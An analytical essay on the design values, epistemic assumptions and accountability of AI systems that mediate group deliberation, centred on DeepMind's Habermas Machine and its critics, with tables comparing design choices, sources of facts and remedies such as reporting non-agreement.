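# Design values and accountability in AI systems that mediate deliberation and produce consensus

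## What AI mediators do and where design choices enter

An AI mediator takes in the views of a group and returns text or guidance to help the group reach a shared position. Most are research systems, though governments already use related software to consult the public. Whoever builds or commissions one has to decide how much to value agreement, whose views count and what the software may treat as knowledge. These decisions affect the text the group sees.

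In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom typed out their opinions on political questions, and a language model then wrote a paragraph that the whole group might accept. One group of five answered the question "Should the government subsidize house prices?" The first participant said it depended on the budget, because some things, such as the health service, were a higher priority. The second said yes, for people in full employment who earn above a minimum. The third also wanted to require a job, and opposed any "handout to the idle". The fourth said no, because prices find their own level and a house is a reward for work and saving. The fifth said yes, if wages stay so low compared with prices.

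The researchers' main model returned a paragraph that begins "We believe" and then repeats the third participant's answer almost word for word, including the remark about the idle and a stray "I wouldn't want". It omits the fourth participant's objection. Five other versions of the system worked from the same answers. One copied the second participant's answer instead. One wrote only that the government should not subsidize house prices. A smaller model added that subsidies would reduce the number of empty properties, which nobody in the group had mentioned. Another produced a statement in favour of subsidies as far as they served the national interest, and the weakest produced one congratulating the prime minister on the government's current policies.

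Some of these texts are failures by weak models, and today's models write much better. But even with better writing, someone would still have to choose what the paragraph should say. A capable drafter could report a majority for conditional subsidies, build on the importance that several of the five attached to work, or describe the disagreement without trying to resolve it. All three would be fair to the answers.

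### Why designers turn to AI

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before they decide or advise. The political scientist James Fishkin, in *Deliberative Democracy*, lists its conditions as good information, discussion in good faith and a balanced account of the competing arguments. A vote or an opinion poll needs none of these. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish deliberation from adding up preferences, because people who deliberate reflect, justify themselves to one another and sometimes change their minds. By that standard, the five people in the housing experiment hardly deliberated, since they wrote alone and never communicated with one another.

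The best-known formal setting for deliberation is the citizens' assembly. Organisers draw a group by lottery to reflect the population, and the group studies a question, usually with expert help, then makes recommendations. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, name France, Canada and Iceland among the countries that have used large assemblies for national policy. They also report that assemblies have sometimes brought opinions together and sometimes polarised them, and have led to both better and worse decisions. Assemblies take a lot of money and time, and Enríquez and colleagues put their typical size at 50 to 200 people, a tiny part of the population that the recommendations affect.

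Other forms of public deliberation can be even slower. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States took 20 years to rewrite its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the trade-offs through many rounds of consultation. They ended with a formula that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

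Democracies aim for political equality (every voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through), but a process that achieves two of these tends to lose the third. Fishkin calls this the "trilemma" of democratic reform. Tessler and colleagues (2026) give an example of each failure. A mass vote is equal and open to all, but people can vote without thinking the issue through. Online forums let anyone join the argument, but organised interests can dominate them. A deliberative poll, in which a representative sample reads balanced material and discusses it before answering a survey, gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but it is hard to extend to large numbers.

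Designers commonly cite this trilemma as their reason for using AI. A language model can read thousands of contributions and draft a response in seconds, so each extra participant adds little cost beyond computing. In principle, a process could then keep an assembly's equality and careful thought while letting everyone take part.

That argument goes further than the evidence supports. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their method could serve hundreds of people at once, but they had tested it only on groups of up to five. In their 2026 paper, they warn that a system that pursues approval in very large groups may produce short, bland statements. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, adds that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and a faster mediator does not give them more time to do so. Fishkin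 offers a solution to the trilemma, describing it as elaborate and expensive but lacking only the political will to carry it out. From that point of view, AI mainly makes deliberation cheaper, and it matters a good deal which parts of the process the savings come from.

### The main kinds of tool

Some systems draft a group statement, a text offered as the participants' shared position. The housing experiment used one such system. Its successor, the Habermas Machine of Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, is the best-known example and outperformed nonprofessional human mediators in their experiments. Participants write a short opinion in private, criticise a first draft, and receive a revised paragraph in the group's name. Each participant communicates only with the system, an arrangement called caucus mediation after the practice of human mediators who meet each party separately. Participants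 can still rate, criticise or reject the statement. The Habermas Machine does not check facts or keep the discussion on topic, so someone else has to do both.

In Polis and Remesh, participants submit short statements and vote on those of other people. The software groups people who voted alike and maps where the groups agree and disagree. Organisers have to interpret the map themselves, and it captures little of the reasoning behind the votes. Enríquez and colleagues still prefer AI that discovers agreement among positions people have already stated, because AI that writes the agreement itself may replace the deliberation it should support. This worry is serious, but discovering agreement also involves design choices. For instance, someone has to decide how alike two voting records must be before the software puts two people in the same group.

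Organisers of a consultation may also receive thousands of written answers, or record hours of talk, and only want to know what is in them. Summarising tools condense this material into themes or an overview. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes one called BCause, which turns a meeting transcript into an argument map, a diagram that links claims to the points for and against them. A summary reports what people said without asking them to agree to it. A group statement makes a stronger claim, and Bakker and colleagues argue that the people whose opinions went into it should be the ones to judge it. In practice the two are easily confused, for example when an official reads a summary as the public's settled view.

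Chat facilitators work inside a live discussion and need not produce a joint text. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested rewordings to one person in a divisive online political conversation. That person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. In a randomised trial, the conversation partners of people with the assistant reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents put their case, though their policy positions did not change. Other facilitators manage the discussion as a whole. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*, a study on Afghanistan, discusses agents that could keep time and encourage members to take part. People still make the arguments and reach the conclusion, but the software influences who speaks and in what tone.

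One process can combine several of these tools. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites the researcher McKinney, who counts eleven possible uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, from setting the agenda to writing the final statement. But plenty of online deliberation uses no AI. De Liddo and colleagues compare seven platforms and list no current role for AI in four.

### The chain of choices

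Whichever tool a process uses, people make several choices before anyone sees a result. The housing experiment is a convenient example because its designers documented most of their choices.

| Step | What someone has to decide | What Bakker and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the process should achieve | Sought the statement with the highest expected approval in the group |
| Question | What to ask, and in what words | Had a language model generate questions from 152 handwritten examples, then removed those likely to draw extremist views |
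| Form of contribution | How people express a view | Collected free text that each person typed alone |
| Drafting | Which model writes, with what training and instructions | Trained a large model further on statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality |
| Selection rule | Which formula turns individual ratings or rankings into one winning statement | Took the draft with the highest average predicted agreement out of 16 |
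| Checks | Who compares the statement with the contributions | Had participants rate each statement for agreement and quality |
| Use of the result | What happens to the statement afterwards | Used it for research only |

The order of the steps matters because each one limits those that follow. A selection rule can only pick from the existing drafts, so a view missing from all 16 cannot win under any formula. A yes-or-no question about subsidies does little to encourage someone who would rather build more houses to say so. Real processes do go back and forth between steps, though. The Habermas Machine, for example, returns to drafting after collecting criticisms.

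Drafting can introduce material that no participant supplied. The instructions to the main housing model described the five opinions as those of a citizens' jury that had reached its view "after a good debate", although no debate had taken place. The online explainer *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the system proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, an idea none of the five participants had raised. A human mediator might have been thanked for the same suggestion. Whether a machine should be free to make such suggestions depends on the purpose of the process, and the designers need to settle that before the first draft.

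Designers often leave their assumptions unstated. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation in AI. Drawing partly on interviews with some of the teams, they found several assumptions that the teams shared but hardly ever stated. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that the technical parts of a system contain such assumptions. The target that the software optimises, its training data and its method of combining opinions all contain an idea of what deliberation is for.

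### Values, epistemic assumptions and accountability

Two sorts of judgement go into these choices. One is a value, which is something the designer treats as good. Bakker and colleagues built their system to maximise the group's expected approval, so they treated agreement as the good to pursue. Another designer might care more about a clear record of who dissented and why.

An epistemic assumption concerns what the designer treats as knowledge or as evidence of a person's view. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample fact sheet that describes the Habermas Machine as giving participants no information and looking for common ground among people who are already informed. In the experiments, participants had five minutes to write down their opinion. Anyone who uses the system this way for a real decision assumes that what people write in five minutes expresses an informed view.

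Researchers could test the assumption by giving half the participants a briefing and checking whether their answers change. No such experiment can establish whether agreement is worth more than a record of dissent, so someone with the authority to decide has to make that choice and defend it.

When a system averages predicted agreement across a group, it gives each person the same weight, which is a value judgment. It also assumes that a score of six from one person means the same as a six from another. A critic may accept the equal weights and still reject this assumption. Bakker and colleagues adopted the assumption "for simplicity". In 2026 Tessler and colleagues called it questionable and pointed out that participants could gain an advantage by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

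Accountability is a relation in which a person or organisation must explain a decision to another, which can question the decision and impose consequences if the explanation is not good enough. Enríquez and colleagues observe that accountability enforces commitments but does not specify which ones, so the people who run a process have to state its values separately.

Suppose a city council had ordered the housing exercise and adopted the main model's paragraph as the residents' view. The council would then be the commissioning body, the organisation that orders the process and receives its result. The fourth participant asks why the paragraph leaves out the objection to subsidies. The laboratory trained the model, a contractor perhaps wrote the question, and the council chose to rely on the answer, so each can blame another. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues ask who should be responsible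 for training and deploying such a system, and they leave the question open. The council could publish the selection rule and the instructions to the model, which would at least explain how the paragraph was produced. But the fourth participant would still have no remedy unless some other body could question the council and make it withdraw the statement.

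## Deciding whether the process should produce agreement

The council in the housing example asked for the residents' view and received one paragraph. A process can aim for one agreed statement, but it can also aim for several statements that together cover the group's opinions, a map of where people disagree, or individual views that each person has thought through more carefully. The commissioning body should choose the aim first, because a system built to write agreed statements will write one whether or not the group agrees.

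### Four possible results

A single statement suits a group that has to adopt a text or act together, such as a neighbourhood association setting its rules or states negotiating a treaty. Tessler and colleagues suggested both uses in 2026, the treaty more speculatively. But a single statement doesn't show how opinions vary within the group. Readers can't tell whether four people like it and a fifth detests it, or whether all five can just about accept it.

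Several statements are more useful than one to a body that will decide later and wants to see the alternatives. The housing group might have produced one paragraph for conditional subsidies and another against any subsidy. The Habermas Machine could return its top few candidates instead of one, but statements selected for broad approval may well be variations on the same compromise. Organisers who want a range of positions have to ask for it. Even then, the statements do not show how many people support each one, or what those supporters would give up to reach a deal.

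A map of disagreement helps most early on, when officials need to know which points are already settled and which need a vote. Polis produces one from votes, and a mediator could write one in prose. But a map records positions at one moment, so a difference that an hour's discussion would have removed can look permanent. It also leaves the decision to its readers, who can pick out the parts that suit them.

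A deliberative poll aims to produce better-considered individual views, and it measures opinion before and after the discussion. The organisers learn what a population might think if it had the time, and the participants learn about the subject. The poll can succeed even if participants finish further apart than they began. But participants do not draft a policy, and the organisers cannot tell from a shift in the average answer which argument caused it.

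### The case against the Habermas Machine

The designers of the Habermas Machine built it to produce a single statement with the widest possible endorsement. Palomo Hernández (2025) criticises that choice in the most detail in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, which examines the designers' published papers for the idea of democracy behind them. Palomo Hernández argues that the designers judge a deliberative process by its efficiency, fairness and scalability, and treat these standards as neutral although each favours a particular view of what deliberation is for.

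Palomo Hernández does not object to efficiency in the sense of saving time and money, but argues that the savings come from leaving out whole phases of deliberation.

The fairness complaint is that the designers follow a utilitarian logic, in which the best statement is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. This fits the 2022 system, which averaged predicted agreement, better than the Habermas Machine, which combines predicted rankings through a voting rule. The deeper objection, which applies to both, is that each system takes people's preferences as given and looks for text that fits them, whereas deliberation should let people work out what their preferences ought to be by hearing and answering reasons.

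The experiments complicate this point, because some participants did change their minds. In one large set of sessions, participants reported after 30% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's. Palomo Hernández replies that these changes did not come from argument between equals, since participants only responded to a text that an algorithm had chosen because people were likely to accept it. That reply seems too strong to me.

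Participants usually gave reasons along with their opinions, and the drafts drew on both, so some reasons reached other participants in paraphrase. But nobody could question the people who had offered them.

The Habermas Machine's designers use "scalability" to mean adding more participants. Palomo Hernández argues that a deliberation also has to affect the political system around it. In Palomo Hernández's account, parties, associations and other collective bodies normally carry arguments from a small forum to the wider public, but they have no role in the Habermas Machine.

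Each participant works alone, writing twice and ranking drafts twice. (The experiments added a final choice between the two winning statements.) Palomo Hernández compares this arrangement to the division of labour in industry, where people repeat a simple task while the machine performs the rest of the process. Because nobody has to defend a view to anyone else, Palomo Hernández concludes that no deliberation has taken place.

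Palomo Hernández's last and most important charge is that the design does not allow a process to end without an agreement, or with the discovery that the parties hold irreconcilable positions. A session without an agreed text would count as a failure. The design also treats the final statement as the end of the matter, when in a democracy people should be able to reopen it.

### What Habermas wrote about agreement

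The designers wrote that they named their system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas because he proposed that "agreement will emerge in the public sphere" when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández calls this a misunderstanding, and Habermas's late work largely supports that criticism.

In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) complains that readers often misunderstand the idea that political discussion is oriented towards agreement. He thinks people who care whether they are right will argue harder. "To argue is to contradict," he writes, and people can learn from one another only if they are free to say no. He judges public debate by the quality of the contributions and calls consensus "in any case unattainable".

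Orientation towards agreement is an attitude. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) explains it through Habermas's distinction between communicative action, in which people use language to reach a mutual understanding, and strategic action, in which they choose whatever means will achieve an end they already have. People with the communicative attitude offer reasons that others could accept and take others' reasons seriously, but they may still disagree at the end. The Habermas Machine does not require participants to have this attitude, and instead aims to produce text they agree with.

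Palomo Hernández draws two further requirements from this tradition: people may dispute anything, including the procedure they are using (reflexivity), and any result may be mistaken and must stay open to challenge (fallibility). Participants in the experiments could criticise a draft but had no way to object to the question, the voting rule or the decision to produce a statement at all.

Habermas's text only partly supports the critic. When he calls consensus unattainable, he is writing about the public sphere, where all citizens can argue openly through the media and in everyday talk, but nobody makes binding decisions. Parliaments and courts do have to make them, and he expects them to do so by majority after argument. A small group that a council has asked for a recommendation falls somewhere between the two, and the passage does not rule out a joint text from such a group.

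Habermas also assumes that citizens agree on one thing, the principles of the constitution. He argues that without this agreement, an outvoted minority would have no reason to accept the result. This suggests that participants in a mediated group need to accept the procedure beforehand much more than they need to agree on the answer.

### Objections to machine-made consensus

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with a machine that generates consensus. These problems concern the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the rationality implicit in the system. Volpe connects them to people's practical autonomy, roughly their ability to govern their conduct by reasons.

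The central principle of Habermas's moral theory, as Monti sets it out, is that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve it as participants in a practical discussion. Five people who endorse a paragraph for five unrelated reasons, or because it reads well, have not given that kind of approval. Inclusion is also a problem, since a housing policy affects tenants and future buyers who never joined the group. So is rationality, because a system that selects sentences for their predicted endorsement is choosing means to a fixed end, which resembles strategic action even if the participants are sincere.

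Monti adds that a language model cannot vouch for a claim as a person can. It has no experience of the world to support a statement of fact, and no place in a community from which to argue that something is right. On this account, a paragraph that begins "We believe" expresses nobody's belief until the participants adopt it as theirs. Whether it counts as their view depends entirely on their approval, so it matters a great deal what they thought they were approving.

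Agonistic theorists go further and doubt that politics should aim for agreement. Palomo Hernández cites the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is unavoidable and part of what makes an issue political. If that is correct, some disputes have no fair midpoint, and a statement that seems to resolve one may only hide who lost. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, want deliberative forums to contribute to an "agonistic public sphere" in which parties, trade unions and social movements fight such conflicts openly.

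Habermas is closer to this position than the usual contrast suggests, since he too describes political disputes as having "a fundamentally agonal character". But he expects argument to bring people nearer to correct solutions. Someone who does not expect this has no reason to treat a map of disagreement as a step towards agreement, and may prefer it as the final product.

### The designers' case for common ground

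Tessler and colleagues began their 2024 paper by writing that society is richer for its many legitimate viewpoints but that people need agreement to act collectively. A deeply divided city council, for example, can leave a conflict of values open for decades, but it still has to pass a budget and decide this year whether to pay a subsidy. The agonistic objection does not easily account for this need to decide.

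The designers also define agreement more loosely than their critics suppose. In 2026 they defined common ground, a term from linguistics, as what people accept for the purposes of conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. It can be shared values, or a statement that "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which then becomes the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. It can also mean that people accept an outcome they dislike as legitimate because the process was fair. The designers themselves cite Mouffe in arguing that a mediator could highlight differences that the whole group recognises.

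The results fit the claim that plural views can persist, whatever pressure towards conformity the process exerted. In the first of the three main sets of sessions, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so more than three-fifths were still divided. Participants reported no change of view after 60% of rounds. In the virtual citizens' assembly, opinion on Brexit did not change.

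The measurements fit the looser definition less well. The designers suggest that a person might endorse a statement as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". But the endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?" Someone who found a statement fair but disliked its content had no obvious way to answer, and readers cannot tell from a high score which kind of approval people gave.

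The 2026 paper also describes the system's texts as proposals that participants may approve or reject, but no group in the experiments voted on whether to issue a statement. Any individual could give a statement the lowest rating, yet the ranking still produced a winner, and the last question was only which of two winners people preferred. Palomo Hernández is therefore right that a session could not end in acknowledged disagreement, though the reason differs slightly from the one in the article. The procedure returned a text whether or not the group agreed, and it had no way to report that the attempt to reach agreement had failed.

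Organisers could correct this with a simple rule. For example, if fewer than four-fifths of the group endorse a statement, they could withhold it and publish how the group divided instead. They would have to set the threshold before anyone saw the results, or they would be strongly tempted to lower it.

### Which criticisms concern the tool

Much of the argument about the Habermas Machine does not distinguish between the software, the way its designers used it in experiments, and features of organised deliberation in general. These distinctions matter to a commissioning body, which can change an experimental procedure far more easily than a trained model.

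| Criticism | Where the problem lies | What organisers could do |
|---|---|---|
| The system favours whatever wins endorsement | The tool, whose reward model predicts how participants would rank each draft | Use a different selection rule, or retrain the model for another aim |
| Every session yields a winning statement | The experimental protocol | Set a minimum level of support and report failures |
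| Participants never argue with one another | The protocol, which used caucus mediation throughout | Hold a discussion before or after the drafting |
| Participants cannot choose the question | The protocol | Let participants propose or amend it |
| Debate stops after one round of criticism | The protocol | Add rounds, or let people reopen the result |
| The forum has no link to parties or unions | Many human-run assemblies as well | Give such bodies a formal part in the process |
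| Someone else turns the talk into text | Many human-run assemblies as well | Let participants draft or amend the text themselves |

Palomo Hernández concedes several of these distinctions, acknowledging that choosing questions is not strictly part of the tool and that many of the criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation. Palomo Hernández still argues that AI reproduces or worsens these faults. The article draws only on the designers' publications, because no one else had run the system.

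Oleart and Palomo Hernández make similar objections to a human-run forum, the European Citizens' Panels, which the European Union convenes to advise on policy. They attended a 2023 panel on virtual worlds. In these panels, facilitators summarised and categorised what people said, and the organisers' team then pooled the proposals and wrote the final set. Panel members could at least talk to one another, but they too voted on a text that others had assembled from their words. Oleart and Palomo Hernández conclude that the process heavily neutralised political conflict.

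In the Habermas Machine experiments, groups became no less divided when participants only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions converged about as much when a human mediator wrote the group's statement as when the AI did. The evidence for this second finding is weak, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of only the rounds in which the group preferred the human's statement. Still, the results suggest that private mediation causes the convergence, whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

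Privacy also has benefits, since participants who write alone face less pressure to please the group and may be more honest. Democracies accept this argument for the secret ballot, although people vote after a public campaign. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that much of the value of deliberation lies in the friction of meeting opponents. He notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another, and warns that a compromise in wording may create only "the illusion of consensus".

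In the designers' surveys, participants frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. How they felt about the people who held those viewpoints is unknown. This may not matter much to a council that needs a short statement on parking, but it matters much more when the same people have to live with the decision and carry it out together.

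### Reporting that a group did not agree

Other kinds of mediation treat failure to agree as an ordinary result. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment with 164 two-party disputes. An impasse occurred in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% of those with no mediator and 58.0% of those with a human mediator, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers could still measure how often mediation failed, which is impossible when every session produces a winner.

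Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system that makes non-agreement one of its main outputs. They designed it for policymakers who want to see the conflicts behind a proposal. It works in three stages:

1. A language model draws up a list of stakeholders for a policy problem and gives each one a demographic identity and a system of values. Users can also supply these themselves. The list must include the main opposing voices, because later stages cannot recover a missing one.
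2. AI agents playing these stakeholders debate the problem under formal rules. Each proposal has to set out its supporting argument. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The software turns these moves into a graph of arguments, and a proposal counts as a consensus only if the debate reconciles the arguments that contradict it.
3. The system reports on each surviving position under several standards, including different ethical traditions and the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals.

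If the stakeholders remain divided, the policymaker receives the competing proposals, the reasons for each and an account of whom each would affect. On the housing question, the policymaker might learn that one side objects to any interference with prices, while another disagrees only about who should qualify. The dispute over who should qualify looks open to compromise, but the one over prices may not be.

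The debaters, however, are simulated stakeholders, not citizens. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that they carry the biases of the underlying models, and that nobody should treat the results as a public consultation. They describe a way to test the system against past policy debates but give no accuracy figures. The rules would also need some changes before real people could use them, because an AI agent that leaves an objection unanswered may have no answer, but a person may just be away.

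The record of unresolved objections does carry over. A mediator working with real contributions could keep the same kind of graph and publish it alongside a group statement or instead of one.

### Signs that vagueness has replaced agreement

If a process is under pressure to produce agreement and has no way to report failure, it can always reach agreement by putting less into the statement. Tessler and colleagues feared that statements for very large groups might be bland, but statements for small groups need not be. In the 2024 experiments, outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators.

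The clearest sign of empty agreement is a statement that rules nothing out. Supporters and opponents of subsidies could both accept "Housing policy should be fair and affordable", and a council could cite it in favour of either position. Phrases such as "where appropriate" are suspect when the group disagreed about exactly where something is appropriate. A call for further study is also suspect if the group was divided over a question of values that no study could settle.

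If approval rose after a revision, organisers can compare the drafts to see whether the new version answered an objection or only deleted the sentence that people had objected to. They can also ask each participant separately what the statement commits the council to do. If the fourth participant in the housing group says "no subsidies" and the fifth says "subsidies while wages stay low", the two have agreed only on the wording.

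The Habermas Machine experiments already collected both people's endorsement of the statement and their own position on the question, and comparing the two can provide a further warning. Suppose a group warmly endorses its statement but still splits three to two on the question. That can be an honest result if the statement describes the split, but if the statement never mentions it, the group has probably approved a text that avoids the question.

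## Setting the question and what counts as a contribution

Participants in the Habermas Machine studies did not choose what to discuss. For the 2022 system, Bakker and colleagues gave a language model ten of their handwritten questions at a time and had it continue the list. They kept a new question if it was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and did not repeat an earlier one. When they had 3,500, they read them all and discarded 578, about one in six.

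The designers had seven reasons for discarding a question. They removed questions that made no sense, relied on jargon, relied on a false assumption, were too broad or too narrow for reasonable disagreement, concerned a decision for another country, or proposed violence. The seventh reason, the risk of extremist or discriminatory views, is the most politically significant. They applied it particularly where the discussion might affect people differently by age, disability, race, religion or sex.

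That is a sensible precaution in a paid experiment with strangers, but a council that applied it strictly would struggle to consult residents about wheelchair access or faith schools, and the people with the most at stake would lose their chance to speak. The designers themselves applied it somewhat flexibly, since their later virtual citizens' assembly discussed asylum and the retirement age.

### How wording limits the answer

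One of the 2022 questions was "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The first participant wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce those in built-up areas. The second wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The third was mostly content and approved of the reductions already made near schools. The system's statement described speed limits as "currently appropriate" and called for stricter enforcement and more public education.

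Two of the three had wanted at least some limits lowered. Poor drafting is partly to blame, but so is the question, which treats "the speed limit" as a single thing and makes it easy to read partial support for lower limits as a no. If the organisers had asked which roads need a lower limit, the first two participants would have had an obvious point of agreement.

Wording also affects how researchers measure agreement. Before and after the sessions, participants rated their agreement with a "position statement", which was the question rewritten as a claim. In the virtual assembly, Tessler and colleagues found that support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Someone who wanted faster decisions on asylum claims but no change to the entry rules could only rate their agreement with easier entry. Organisers can check how much the wording affects the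 results by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

### Who controls the agenda

The political theorist Robert Dahl made control of the agenda one of the criteria for a democratic process. The members themselves must be able to decide which matters go on the agenda, and how. Without that power, a group can vote freely on everything put to it without ever voting on the issue it cares about most.

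The experiments did not meet this criterion. Palomo Hernández writes that "the AI system itself is in charge of defining the political agenda". This overstates the software's role, because the designers wrote the examples and read every question the software produced. But the complaint is just as serious if the designers were in charge, because the participants had almost no say in the agenda.

Ordinary people had a little influence over the assembly's agenda. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which describes the assembly's data, explains that the designers chose the nine assembly questions from a pool of about 5,500, based on how important participants in earlier sessions had rated the topics. Those participants were not members of the assembly, and they could rate only topics that the designers had already approved. The assembly's members could not add questions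 of their own.

None of this is built into the mediator, so a council, a union branch or the participants themselves could supply the question. The designers also tested the Habermas Machine on topics missing from its training data and got similar results. But those questions had passed the same vetting, so the test provides little evidence about how the system would handle questions the designers would have rejected, some of which residents will probably ask if they set their own agenda.

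In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest using large online dialogues to help the public set the agenda before a formal assembly meets. This would come closer to meeting Dahl's criterion. Organisers would still have to refuse some proposals, and they should say which ones and why.

### What a short written opinion leaves out

Participants in the 2024 experiments had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words, and they wrote 65 on average. The 2022 rules were stricter than a consultation needs. The software blocked pasting, the instructions prohibited consulting outside sources, and the draft left out the opinion of anyone who ran out of time.

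These conditions favour people who type quickly and already know what they think. Sixty-five words are enough for a position and a reason or two, but not for many qualifications or an account of someone applying for a benefit and getting the wrong form three times.

Having people write alone removes some familiar inequalities. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, point out that status and gender often affect how long people speak in a group, and that text under an alias hides many of the cues that give some speakers extra weight. But differences in writing skill then matter more, and the mediator can increase their effect. Its reward model uses only a person's written opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, so if the opinion is unclear, their simulated vote may go to the wrong draft.

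Tessler and colleagues compare this to giving some voters a confusing ballot. They warn that language models may be less accurate for people who most naturally write in non-standard English or in another language. They propose that the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure of someone's preferences, or show people its predictions and let them correct mistakes. Either would restore a little of what people lose by writing privately instead of meeting, where another participant can ask what they meant.

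Institutional language can keep people out of a deliberation before they write anything. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) explains that institutions develop registers, varieties of language suited to their work, which outsiders find hard to read and harder to imitate. Academic English, for instance, turns "how quickly cracks grow in glass" into "glass crack growth rate", and the reader has to know how the four nouns fit together. People who can't follow an invitation to take part will not answer it, and officials may discount a reply that breaks their conventions.

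Sharoff describes iDem, a project funded by the European Union that uses language models to simplify official text for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that 92% to 96% of sentences needed simplifying. One example gives life expectancy at birth in Scotland for "males" and "females". The simpler version says how long boys and girls born there were expected to live.

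Sharoff also suggests the reverse, using AI to turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions prefer. This could help people get a hearing, but it doesn't change the institution's preference and may remove useful detail from the story. For example, if a carer describes changing buses three times to reach a hospital appointment and the software returns "public transport links are inadequate", the council no longer knows which route to fix. Organisers who offer this kind of help should have each person approve the new version of their story and should keep the original attached to it.

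Some people may stay away because AI is involved. Sharoff cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany in which participants were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. Those sceptical of AI were the most reluctant.

### Reasons, stories and automated scores

Researchers who measure the quality of deliberation use two standards. The older one, often called Type I, is based on Habermas's ideals and covers rational argument and civility. Type II adds other ways of communicating, such as storytelling and expressing emotion, partly to avoid excluding people who rarely make formal arguments.

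Software can now apply both. Frey, Bhattacharya, Wiedemann and Puschmann (2026) tested several language models and used the most suitable one to score 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the platform X. They found that language models can reliably detect Type II features, which are harder to score because they are rarer and often implicit. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational and constructive. Other users replied to one another more, joked more, and were more often angry or rude.

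A score based only on rationality and civility would therefore tend to rank public figures above the people answering them. For example, a resident might write, "My mother spent last winter in one room because that was all we could heat." The sentence contains no argument for any policy, so a Type I scorer would probably mark it down. A council could still learn something from it about heating costs that a well-argued paragraph might not include.

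The broader standard has its own problems, because a moving story may be untrue or unusual, and a scorer that rewards emotion could encourage people to perform it. Reporting the two scores separately avoids having to weigh civility against storytelling. The narrow standard does little harm when a researcher uses it to compare discussions, but an organiser who uses it to decide which contributions reach the mediator is silencing people. A more accurate scorer would not fix this, because the objection is to filtering by civility at all.

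There is some evidence that telling stories does not put a speaker at a disadvantage when the listeners are language models. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues told AI agents to argue in styles that ranged from personal stories and emotional appeals to structured logic. The style had no detectable effect on how closely the group's final budget matched what the agent's client wanted. The experiment involved no human readers, so we cannot infer from it how an official would respond.

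### Combining opinions or informing them first

A mediator can combine opinions as people give them, or the process can first try to improve the information behind them. Suppose three people in a group of five oppose releasing prisoners early because they believe that reoffending has doubled, when in fact it has fallen. A mediator that combines opinions as given may report their view faithfully, including the mistake. If the organisers supply the figures before asking for opinions, the group may reach a different conclusion.

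The designers of the Habermas Machine chose the first approach. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information and prioritized combining opinions fairly. They had acknowledged in 2024 that ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement, and pointed out that other democratic procedures share this weakness. Elections, for example, do not test voters on the facts. But the virtual assembly left out the evidence phase that citizens' assemblies normally have.

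Informing people first means that someone has to decide what the facts are. The main options give that power to different people.

| Source of facts | Where organisers use or might use it | Who controls the facts | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced briefing material | Deliberative polls | Whoever writes and approves the briefing | It cannot answer a question that its writers did not foresee |
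| Expert testimony | Ireland's Citizens' Assembly | Whoever invites the experts, and then the experts | Members may have no way to judge between experts who disagree |
| An AI source of information | An assistant that participants consult before or during discussion | The model's developer and whoever chooses its documents | A wrong answer can sound as good as a right one |
| Fact-checking by participants | Community Notes on X, where users add context to posts | The participants and whoever sets the rule for showing a note | A mistake that most participants share may survive |

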